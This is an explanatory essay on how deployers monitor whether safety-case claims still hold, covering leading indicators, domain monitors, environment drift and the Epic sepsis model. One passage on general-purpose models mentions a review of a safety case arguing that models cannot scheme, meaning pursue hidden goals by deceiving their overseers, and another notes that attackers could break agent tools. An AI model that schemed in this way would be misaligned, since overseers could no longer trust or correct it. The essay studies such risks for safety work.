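These triggers differ in how directly they count against a claim. A high rate of missed pedestrians conflicts directly with the claim about performance. A camera that nobody has calibrated for six months may still be accurate, but the owners no longer have recent evidence that it is. An unapproved software version might be better than the approved one, but the developers' tests and design review covered different software, so engineers have to find out what changed before they can rely on that part of the case.

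The rate of missed pedestrians is also the hardest of these to measure, because a car can't report a pedestrian it didn't detect. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, met this problem while planning monitoring for prototype vehicles in a German research project. They suggest substitutes, such as the software's estimates of its own uncertainty and measurements of weather and time of day. For cars that combine three sensors by majority vote, Koopman suggests counting how often one sensor disagrees with the other two. This finds pedestrians whom one sensor missed. But if two sensors miss a pedestrian, the disagreement is counted against the sensor that was right, and if all three do, nothing is counted.

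Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present their method as an improvement on relying largely on engineering judgement. Engineers still need judgement to decide which events are foreseeable and to justify setting a trigger at 10% instead of 5%. The method adds a fixed list of places to look and a recorded reason for each monitor, so that a reviewer can spot a claim that has no monitor. Their evidence so far is a simplified example. They planned to have independent engineers carry out case studies and to check how well the monitors work in operation.

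### Why the 10% trigger fires early

The trigger for missed pedestrians depends on the miss rate in testing, which is lower than the rate the safety requirement allows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the requirement allows 10 misses per 1,000 miles and the software missed 5 per 1,000 miles in testing. The trigger is then 5.5 misses per 1,000 miles. A rate of 6 would set it off, even though the software would still be well within the requirement.

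The tests may not predict performance on the road. Other claims depend on the same tests, so the problem may affect them too. Engineers who waited for the rate to reach 10 would discover the mismatch only when the margin had gone. If they investigate at 5.5, they may find unusual weather, unrepresentative tests or a badly chosen trigger. They may also find that other ways of detecting pedestrians are making up the shortfall, in which case they can record that as a rebuttal and leave the car in service.

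An early trigger causes more false alarms, and how many depends largely on the length of the exposure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count misses over 1,000 miles of operation. With the invented figures, software that performed as it did in testing would average 5 misses over that distance. If misses occur independently, chance alone would produce 6 or more in 38% of such periods. Over 100,000 miles, the trigger would be 550 misses, and the same software would exceed it only about 1% of the time. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 10 days, so a large fleet can use the longer exposure without a long delay. A company with only two or three cars would have to choose between frequent false alarms and late warnings.

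### Assumptions that the written case leaves out

Eight of the nine monitors cover the car and its software, and one covers the car's surroundings. The checks on calibration and software versions would catch some lapses by the company, but none of the monitors checks whether managers supervise the fleet properly. That gap is to be expected, since the engineers started from an argument about object detection.

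Leveson's method is also meant to cover management. It is a response to how many industries have chosen leading indicators, by looking for a few signs that apply everywhere, such as maintenance backlogs, small leaks, equipment failures and staff survey results. Leveson finds that decades of effort, especially in the petrochemical industry, have made little progress. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

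One likely reason is that a general measure has no fixed connection to what keeps a particular plant safe. A maintenance backlog might consist of peeling paint at one refinery and faulty pressure gauges at another. Even a specific measure can lose its connection to safety. At the Bhopal chemical plant, staff switched off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning of rising temperatures.

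Leveson instead defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a particular safety assumption has failed or is weakening. To find the assumptions, analysts draw a diagram of the system's control structure. It shows everyone and everything that controls the system, from regulators and managers down to operators and software, along with the instructions each gives and the feedback each receives. Analysts then take each controller's responsibilities and ask how its actions could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, do something harmful, act too early or too late, stop too soon, or carry on too long. They work out what could lead to each of these and what the designers were relying on to prevent it.

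One of Leveson's examples is the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA set up after the loss of Columbia. Among other things, its officials approved waivers, which let a project depart from a technical requirement. The analysis identified several ways this could go wrong. Officials might approve an unsafe waiver, waivers might become routine, or reviews might take so long that engineers began to work around them. The time officials take to grant an approval is therefore a leading indicator, though an argument about the shuttle's equipment would be unlikely to lead to it. If approval times rise significantly, NASA should find out why before engineers start avoiding the reviews.

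The same kind of analysis applies to TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some of its assumptions concern the surroundings, such as that there will be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Others concern people, such as that pilots will obey TCAS if it contradicts an air traffic controller, that airlines will train them to do so, and that two controllers will be on duty. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The Swiss centre handling them had for some time been breaking the rule requiring two controllers at night, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. Nobody had checked whether pilots obeyed TCAS in such conflicts. Leveson argues that these failed assumptions could have served as leading indicators. The staffing, at least, would have been easy to check from a rota.

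A full analysis produces a long list of assumptions. An assumption that could plausibly fail counts as vulnerable, and Leveson ranks the vulnerable ones by how severe the consequences would be. The ranking ignores likelihood, mainly because nobody can estimate it well for new technology or for changes in human behaviour. Teams calculating the risk of the same system have come up with very different figures. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't easily imagine how it would happen. Analysts often make this judgement before they have studied the possible causes, and a hazard they dismiss at that stage may get no further attention until it causes an accident.

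Leveson accepts that plausibility is partly a stand-in for likelihood. It is easier to say honestly whether an assumption could fail than to give a probability, but this question removes few assumptions from the list, because almost any assumption about human behaviour could fail. Severity doesn't help choose between two assumptions that could both lead to a fatal crash. An organisation with few staff will probably still guess at likelihood.

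The lists have so far been long but manageable. An early version of the method identified 250 risks for NASA's new authority, most of which didn't need continual assessment. At a drinking water plant, Dokas and colleagues used a related method to find 43 warning signs, only 6 of which staff already used. The plant added 14 signs to its safety management system. This is decent evidence that the method finds things that experienced staff have missed and consider worth watching, but it doesn't show that the plant became safer.

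Leveson wants every indicator to come with the assumption it tests, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. This is close to what Hawkins and Ryan Conmy require, so a company can use Leveson's method to look for unstated conditions, then add them to the case as claims and set triggers for them. An analyst who included garages in the control structure of a self-driving fleet might ask whether a busy garage would sign off a calibration it hadn't done. The six-month trigger wouldn't catch this, because the record would look fine, but a spot check of recently calibrated cameras would.

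### An application to UK roads

*Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to study why road deaths in the UK have stopped falling. Great Britain recorded 1,633 deaths in 2024, slightly more than the year before.

They listed the organisations involved, from the Department for Transport to ambulance services, and drew a control structure for them. They didn't carry out a full hazard analysis. For each instruction or piece of feedback, they asked whether it is available when needed, arrives in time and is accurate, who has authority over it, and within what limits it is valid. Each answer became an assumption. They then gave indicators, a supervisor and corrective actions for four of the assumptions.

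| Assumption | Leading indicators | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A car can call 999 automatically after a qualifying crash | Share of eligible crashes that produce a successful data message; errors in processing messages | Operations manager at the emergency call centre |
| Ambulances take eligible patients directly to a major trauma centre in the required time | Time taken to transfer patients between hospitals | Major trauma coordinator |
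| Signs at roadworks are correct and match the approved plan | Share of sites with an approved plan; faults found in audits; share of time that signs work | Work-zone safety manager |
| Only people with the authority to do so assign, approve and close actions after a road safety inspection | Share of actions closed on time; size of the backlog | Safety staff at the road authority |

The last row shows how easily an indicator can fail to test its assumption. The assumption is about who closes an action, but the indicators measure how quickly it is closed, so the score would be perfect even if an unauthorised person closed every action on time. The table also lacks the thresholds the method calls for, so under UL 4600's definition its indicators are still only metrics.

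The comparison with existing measures is more useful. The European Commission tracks eight aspects of road safety, including speed, seat belts, drink-driving and care after a crash. El Badaoui and colleagues tried to fit the instructions and feedback in their control structure into these eight categories, and needed eight new ones for the rest. These include staff competence, funding, the reliability of accident data, and whether organisations complete the actions that audits call for. This supports Leveson's view that modelling the control structure reveals management conditions that ordinary safety statistics miss.

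El Badaoui and colleagues go further and conclude that continuous monitoring of these assumptions is essential for safety. Their study can't support this conclusion because it reports no data from using the indicators. They acknowledge that the method generates many assumptions and that they haven't yet developed a way to prioritize them.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A weakness of both methods is that engineers monitor only for failures they have thought of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy consider events that engineers could foresee, and analysts using Leveson's method can overlook a scenario. Ratiu and colleagues raise the possibility that no set of indicators could be enough for a complex system in a changing world.

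Companies can at least make better lists of what could go wrong. Schubert and colleagues search for problems starting from both the safety argument and the components, with experts on each component listing the failures they know about. For a camera, these include glare from direct sunlight, overheating and a plastic bag over the lens. None of these appears by name among the nine monitors in the self-driving example. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses published cases to classify defeaters, which are anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. A team can use such a list to look for problems its members might prefer not to see. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, since new ones keep turning up during audits and maintenance. These methods help teams remember known problems, but they can't identify problems that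 nobody has recorded.

Incident reports are the simplest way to learn about unforeseen failures, because the person who reports an incident doesn't need to know its cause. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include them among their nine monitors. Leveson also recommends them but warns against depending on them, because they cover only what has already happened, people don't report everything, and investigators often stop at a simple chain of failures. Their value depends heavily on what the organisation does next. When an organisation fails to anticipate a serious incident, Leveson wants it to find out whether it lacked a suitable indicator, didn't check the one it had, or ignored a warning. If it lacked an indicator, the reason may point to other assumptions that it missed in the same way.

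Koopman proposes measuring the unknown more directly by counting surprises, which are situations that the developers didn't realise they had to design for. Possible signs are objects that the software classifies with low confidence, or whose classification keeps changing. The Uber vehicle in Tempe kept reclassifying the pedestrian. If its software had done the same in earlier tests, a count of such changes might have warned Uber that the software had trouble with people pushing bicycles.

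The idea comes from software testing, where engineers estimate how many bugs remain from the number they find each week. If a fleet drives for 3,000 hours without a surprise, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only while the cars keep driving in similar conditions, and only if somebody would have noticed a surprise. Engineers also have to examine each candidate surprise, since many will be ordinary software faults. A rise in the rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the world has changed. The main problem the method misses is software that is wrong with complete confidence, because it shows none of the usual signs.

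Ratiu and colleagues check the indicators themselves. They begin by writing out the argument that a company implicitly makes when it relies on indicators, namely that it has chosen enough of the right ones, that it collects and analyses violations in time, and that its responses work. They then apply Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method to this argument, find 11 ways to challenge it, and propose eight meta-indicators to detect when a challenge has come true. These include the following situations:

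- A loss occurs, but no indicator lower in the case gave a warning.
- An indicator for a high-level claim is outside its threshold, but those for the claims beneath it are not.
- New violations of an indicator arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones.
- Staff can't find a definite cause for a violation.
- The same violation happens again after the company has responded to it.

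The other three cover repeated violations that the data don't explain, revised indicators that still fail to predict trouble, and restrictions on the system that don't prevent further violations.

Suppose a self-driving car nearly hits a pedestrian while the rate of missed pedestrians, the camera drift and all the other low-level indicators look normal. The company can conclude that it wasn't measuring whatever went wrong, even before it knows what that was. This is an answer to the completeness objection, because engineers can detect a gap in their monitoring without having imagined the failure that exposed it. A meta-indicator about backlogs instead shows when violations are arriving faster than staff can deal with them.

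Ratiu and colleagues say their set of meta-indicators is incomplete, and they have not yet validated it. The main limitation is that the meta-indicators for detecting missing indicators work only after something has visibly gone wrong. Near misses may reveal a missing indicator early enough, but only if the company records them. A company that discouraged staff from reporting near misses would see fewer signs of missing indicators, so its monitoring would appear to be working well.

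## Monitoring the operating conditions

Software can easily check that a chest X-ray came from a tested model of machine, because the image file records the model. Most operating conditions are harder to check. To monitor "good weather", for example, somebody must first decide which measurements count as good weather and find an instrument that takes them.

### Writing the domain as measurable limits

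Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center monitored the operating conditions of software that helps an air taxi land. The software checks images from an onboard camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* follows guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, that separates the operating conditions of the aircraft from the narrower ones of its machine-learning component.

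| Parameter | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Location | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight and good weather | No direct limit, but checks on image quality |

The detector's limits are narrower because each parameter affects the image. People look smaller from higher up, speed can blur them, and tilting the camera changes their outline. The zones have plain backgrounds because trees, cars and houses would make detection harder. The team set the exact values from its training data and engineering judgement.

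EASA's definition includes the range of each parameter, how often different values occur within that range, and how one limit depends on another. For example, a given speed blurs the ground more at 20 metres than at 50, so the speed limit might depend on altitude. A domain can also include rules unrelated to physics. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.

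Engineers still lack a common way to write down a system's operating domain. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) borrows terms from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving, to list the weather, the moving objects, the fixed scenery and the attributes of each. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, want to write the domain once, in a format software can read, and use it both to generate test scenarios and to build the monitor. This would help keep the monitor's limits the same as those in the tests. For road vehicles, a UN working group lists a shared vocabulary for domains as a future topic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

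### Ways to detect a departure

A system that is safe only within a certain domain needs a way to detect when it has left that domain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the safety case must show that this detection is accurate enough.

The most dependable method is to measure the condition directly. The air taxi's sensors gave its position, speed and tilt without using the camera. The software still had to calculate height above the ground, by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the satellite reading, which gives height above a standard model of the Earth. Direct measurement misses any condition that has no sensor, and none of these sensors measured the weather.

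The team made 12 test flights with mannequins in place of people. On some flights it deliberately broke the detector's limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The detector found 51% of the figures in a random sample of 587 images, and 87% in the images taken within the limits. This difference overstates the monitor's benefit, because several flights were far outside the limits. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the figures, so meeting every limit would not be enough for an air taxi to rely on it. The monitors did not yet control the aircraft.

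Input rules check the data the software receives. A hospital could reject any X-ray that comes from the wrong machine model, has a low resolution or shows a patient outside the tested age range. Staff can understand these rules and predict what they will reject. But the rules miss anything the file omits or records incorrectly, such as a patient moving during the exposure.

Statistical comparison measures properties of each input and checks how common those values were in the training or test data. Torens and colleagues used four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. On the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so measuring only those three would have missed the fault. The edge score, however, was at most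 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights within the domain without it. Checking properties one at a time can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values, so the team proposed a combined measure that accounts for how the properties usually vary together.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can learn what normal data look like instead of relying on a few chosen properties. Some examine only the input, while others examine the model's internal values as it processes the input and raise an alarm if these differ from the values that accompanied correct answers in training. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat monitors of internal values as a separate category in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An alarm from such a monitor could mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the model is processing an ordinary input incorrectly.

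One study compared three monitors on software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against limits, another checked four image properties against the training data, and the third checked the software's internal values. The software made an error on 20% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the study's results.

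| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images that contained an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and tilt | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Internal values | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 24% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors, so the first two monitors did little better than chance. The position limits still matter, because a safety case built on landings within them provides no evidence about landings outside them. But a deployer shouldn't assume that a domain monitor will catch the software's mistakes. Together, the three monitors also rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily, and Dario and colleagues consider such losses too high for safety-critical use.

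The team then degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the monitor of image properties rejected 95% of them, although the software was right about 70% of the rejected images. The domain excluded fog, so the alarms correctly indicated that conditions were outside it, but they were poor predictors of errors. With a moderate frosted blur, the same monitor missed 85% of the software's errors.

None of these methods reliably detects an input that looks familiar but now means something else. Suppose a hospital's records use the code "no previous scan" for patients who have never had one. After the hospital merges two databases, the code also covers patients whose old scans nobody has looked for. The code is as common as before, but software that relies on it will now draw wrong conclusions. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) sets up a similar problem for AI agents. An agent receives the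 same request in six episodes, and after the third the researchers alter the database records that determine the right answer. A monitor that checked only the request would detect nothing unusual. The deployer would have to track changes to the records or regularly ask the agent questions whose current answers the deployer knows.

### Why most alarms are false

Departures from the domain are often rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 X-rays, and 100 of them (1%) lie outside the domain. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

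If half of the 10,000 X-rays in a supplier's test lay outside the domain, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. That percentage depends on the mix of X-rays, so the hospital needs to know both error rates and estimate what share of its own patients' X-rays lie outside the domain.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. The hospital could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more of the 100. The hospital could instead run a second detector on the 585 flagged X-rays. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77% would be right. But the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, because an unusual but harmless image can trigger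 both.

Whether 585 alarms are too many depends on the response. The hospital can probably manage if a clinician reads each flagged X-ray without the tool's help, but it can't if each alarm stops the service until an engineer investigates. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 X-rays that the detector passes are outside the domain.

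### Estimating performance when the situation is uncertain

Performance also varies within the domain. A car's software may be approved for both sunshine and fog but work much better in sunshine, and the car may not be able to detect with certainty which it is in. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to estimate performance in each situation from operating data.

Engineers first divide the domain into situations. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, give eight situations. The software can run in shadow mode, where engineers record its output but the car doesn't act on it. For each situation, they count successes (*r*) and failures (*s*). With a neutral starting assumption, the estimated success rate is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), and the uncertainty is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), which shrinks as data accumulate. When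 the situation is uncertain, the method splits each observation between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance of rain and the software fails, the count of failures rises by 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

In a simulation of 5,000 cycles with known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values. Herd and colleagues then tested an object detector on 10,000 driving images labeled for weather and time of day. These are the results for detecting people.

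| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall rate does not show the problem in fog. The fog estimate comes from only 22 people, but the difference is probably real. If the detections were independent, a 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate.

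The evidence is much weaker when the situation is uncertain. Both experiments used known situations, so they didn't test the rule for splitting observations. Herd and colleagues did simulate mislabelling by moving up to half of the clear-day observations into the results for worse conditions, which made the software look better in those conditions. They conclude that the method is robust to moderate mislabelling, because the ranking of situations stayed the same.

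That conclusion looks too optimistic for rare situations. Under the paper's formula, mislabeling 1% of the clear-day observations (42 of them) as foggy dawn or dusk would raise the estimate there from 25% to 51%. It would also cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look more certain. Splitting observations wouldn't prevent this, because if the car gave every clear-day observation a 1% chance of being foggy, the rule would still add 42 observations to the fog count. It would be safer to have staff check the labels for rare situations by hand, which is easy with 22 observations.

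Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Ten conditions with two values each would create 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it would respond slowly if the software's performance changed.

### Brief departures and environment drift

A car that drives into fog may leave its domain for only a few minutes. The monitor has to detect this within seconds, and the car has to slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. In the air taxi design, the software discards images from outside the domain and turns on a warning light. A counter shows how many it discarded in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides whether to abort. The designers also need a rule for when the software may resume, or an aircraft hovering at the 50-metre limit could switch it on and off repeatedly. *Runtime Monitors for Operational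 Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that could give earlier warning because they learn to predict from recent observations when a system is about to leave its domain.

Environment drift is a change in a system's surroundings after the system has been assessed. It can happen over months while every input stays within the limits. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 3% of cancers in patients under 70 and 9% in older patients. If two-thirds of the patients with cancer are under 70, it misses 5% overall. If the local population ages until two-thirds of the patients with cancer are over 70, it misses 7%, although the tool hasn't changed and no patient is outside the tested age range. If 90% were over 70, it would miss 8.4%, which is above the hospital's limit of 8%.

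To detect this, the hospital has to compare its patient mix over weeks or months with the mix in the safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists the two checks separately for robots: whether site conditions remain within their declared range, and whether the mix of work still resembles the mix in the evaluation.

An unreliable detector can still be useful for this slower check. If the share of X-rays outside the domain rises from 1% to 3%, the detector described above will raise 755 alarms per 10,000 X-rays instead of 585. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 50, so the rise is clear even though most of the alarms are still false. The hospital must compare each month with the original assessment, not with the month before. If the share rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, the total grows by only 17 alarms each month, which looks like chance. After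 ten months, the total has reached 755.

The response also depends on whether the system or its environment has changed. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes restricting, re-evaluating or suspending a system whose own behaviour has changed too much. When the environment has changed, it calls for recertifying the system under the new conditions or revising the domain, because the original assessment no longer describes where the system works. Handing each X-ray to a clinician would deal with a brief fault in a machine, but it wouldn't correct a safety case that describes the wrong population.

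Reassessment is expensive, and one practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warns against repeating it after every minor change. If the hospital has estimates for each group of patients, it can recalculate the expected miss rate when its patient mix changes. It can then note a rise from 5% to 5.3% without reassessing, and reassess well before the rate reaches 8%. This calculation assumes that performance within each group hasn't changed, which the hospital has to check separately by measuring accuracy.

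### General-purpose models

Unlike altitude and speed, the uses of a general-purpose language model have no obvious limits. People can ask it to summarise a contract, write software or suggest a diagnosis. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every function and every setting. Deployers also have difficulty detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they usually don't know what the training data contained and an ordinary-looking request can be for a task that nobody tested.

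A safety case for the model alone is therefore incomplete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving the people in charge. The review found that the case described the models and their tests but not the system in which they would be deployed. It recommends that a safety case state which model version and deployment context it covers, and the level of capability beyond which it no longer holds.

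The deployer has to supply much of this with little help. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They found that such customers would benefit if the model came with a safety case they could build on, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide one.

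What the deployer can do is limit its own use of the model. Suppose a hospital uses one to draft discharge letters.

| What the hospital limits | Example of a limit | How it checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Staff can request only a discharge letter, through a fixed form | Software rejects other requests, and staff review a sample | A doctor types a question about treatment into the notes field |
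| Users | Only trained doctors on two wards have access | Login records | Doctors share a login |
| Data | The model can read only the current patient's record | Access records | The record contains another patient's notes |
| Tools | The model can save a draft but can't send it or order drugs | Permission settings and records of each action | An update changes what a permitted tool does |

These limits can remove whole hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system does not need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and should not be able to. The hospital could also check whether use stays within the limits by sorting a weekly sample of requests by task and counting those that match none of the tasks it tested. A rising count would show that doctors had found new uses for the model, which the hospital could then test or block.

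Limits on tools need the most upkeep, because other companies often control the tools. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary software, lists redesigned screens, new permission prompts and changes in the order of steps as reasons to keep re-evaluating. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the skills that developers give to agents, such changes can break a skill that nobody has altered, and an attacker could cause them deliberately. The survey found that current systems largely lack ways to detect this early. A deployer can at least record the version of every tool and rerun a fixed set of tasks with known answers whenever a tool changes. It should also run the tasks on a schedule, since a supplier may change a tool without notice.

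A domain monitor's coverage depends on how many of these limits the deployer can enforce. The hospital can enforce most of them in software. A company with a public chatbot can restrict the chatbot's tools and data, but it has much less control over who uses the chatbot and what they ask. The company's safety case therefore has to rely more on how the model behaves when people use it in untested ways.

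## Monitoring technical performance

A system can make more mistakes than its safety case allows even when the deployer keeps it within all its limits. To detect this, someone has to compare the system's answers with the right ones, which may arrive months late or not at all. Serious mistakes may also be too rare for one organisation to estimate quickly how often they happen.

### Which errors to count

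The safety case for the chest X-ray tool makes a claim about missed cancers, so the hospital should measure those as a share of the X-rays that show cancer. Overall accuracy can hide a rise in missed cancers. Suppose the hospital examines 10,000 patients a year, and 200 of them have lung cancer. If the tool went from missing 5% of cancers to missing 7.5%, it would miss five more cancers, but its accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. A program that called every X-ray clear would miss all 200 cancers and still be 98% accurate. The hospital should count false alarms separately, because they harm different patients in a different way.

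An overall miss rate can also hide poor performance for one group, like the patients over 70 in the earlier example. The hospital should use the hazards in the safety case to decide in advance which groups to monitor, such as age bands or machine models. If it instead searches through dozens of groups every month, some will look bad by chance alone.

Monitoring should separately count the cases where a tool gives no answer in time. A tool that rejects difficult X-rays, or returns its result after the clinician has finished, can have a low miss rate and still protect few patients.

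### Late, missing and selective answers

A later scan, a biopsy or the course of the patient's illness can show whether the tool read an X-ray correctly. This can take months, and the hospital may never find out if the patient moves away. Selection bias is a more serious problem, because hospitals mostly investigate people who already look ill. If only the patients whom the tool flags get a follow-up scan, those scans will confirm the cancers it found but reveal none that it missed, so the tool will appear to miss nothing.

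Hospitals often use clinicians' reports in place of the true diagnoses, but these reports omit cancers that both the tool and the clinician missed. They can also mislead the hospital about trends. Suppose the tool still misses 50 cancers out of 1,000, but clinicians become less careful and catch only 25 of those instead of 40. The apparent miss rate falls from 4% to 2.6% (25 out of 975), even though the number of patients who go home undiagnosed rises from 10 to 25. The reports can still reveal that a tool has started to miss obvious cancers.

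The share of X-rays that the tool flags is easier to measure but less informative. If the tool also flags 5% of healthy patients, it flags about 680 X-rays in 10,000. A rise in the miss rate from 5% to 7.5% would lower that total by only 5, and the total routinely varies by 25 by chance. A sudden fall to 400 would still be worth investigating, since it would probably mean that something had broken. Processor and memory use are no substitute for measuring the miss rate either. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) notes that a model's performance can decline while both stay normal.

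To better estimate how many cancers the tool misses, the hospital can match its patients against a cancer register after a year. This finds patients diagnosed at other hospitals, but the result is a year old. The hospital can also ask experts to reread a random sample of X-rays without seeing the original results. But the tool misses only about one cancer for every 1,000 X-rays it calls clear, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain no missed cancers.

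A better plan is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. The hospital could reread half of the X-rays that the tool scored just below its alarm level and 2% of the others it cleared. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss found in the first group as 2 and each one in the second as 50. The estimate is unbiased as long as staff choose X-rays at random within each group, though a single miss in the second group can change it a lot.

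### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a program in 2018 that predicts sepsis from patients' records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the program covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). At the alert level they tested, the program raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The program also identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert is most likely to help.

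Researchers often summarise the performance of such a model with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's model achieved 63%.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUROC would have stayed at 63% because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis under Epic's definition of sepsis but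 objects that this definition relies on billing codes, which are imprecise.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with AUROCs ranging from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study in which the model was found to do worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

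In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the systems, they set the alert level at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study. The last row of the table follows from their results.

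| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert level needed to catch 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases caught, if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

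The second version did better than the first at every site, but the AUROC is a poor guide to what staff experience. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Alert levels also differ so much between sites that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's.

Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. This is reasonable in a study of the model's predictions. But if Michigan claimed in its safety case that the model warns of 60% of sepsis cases, the claim would be wrong. The real figure would be about 42% once the excluded patients, who had no usable prediction, were counted.

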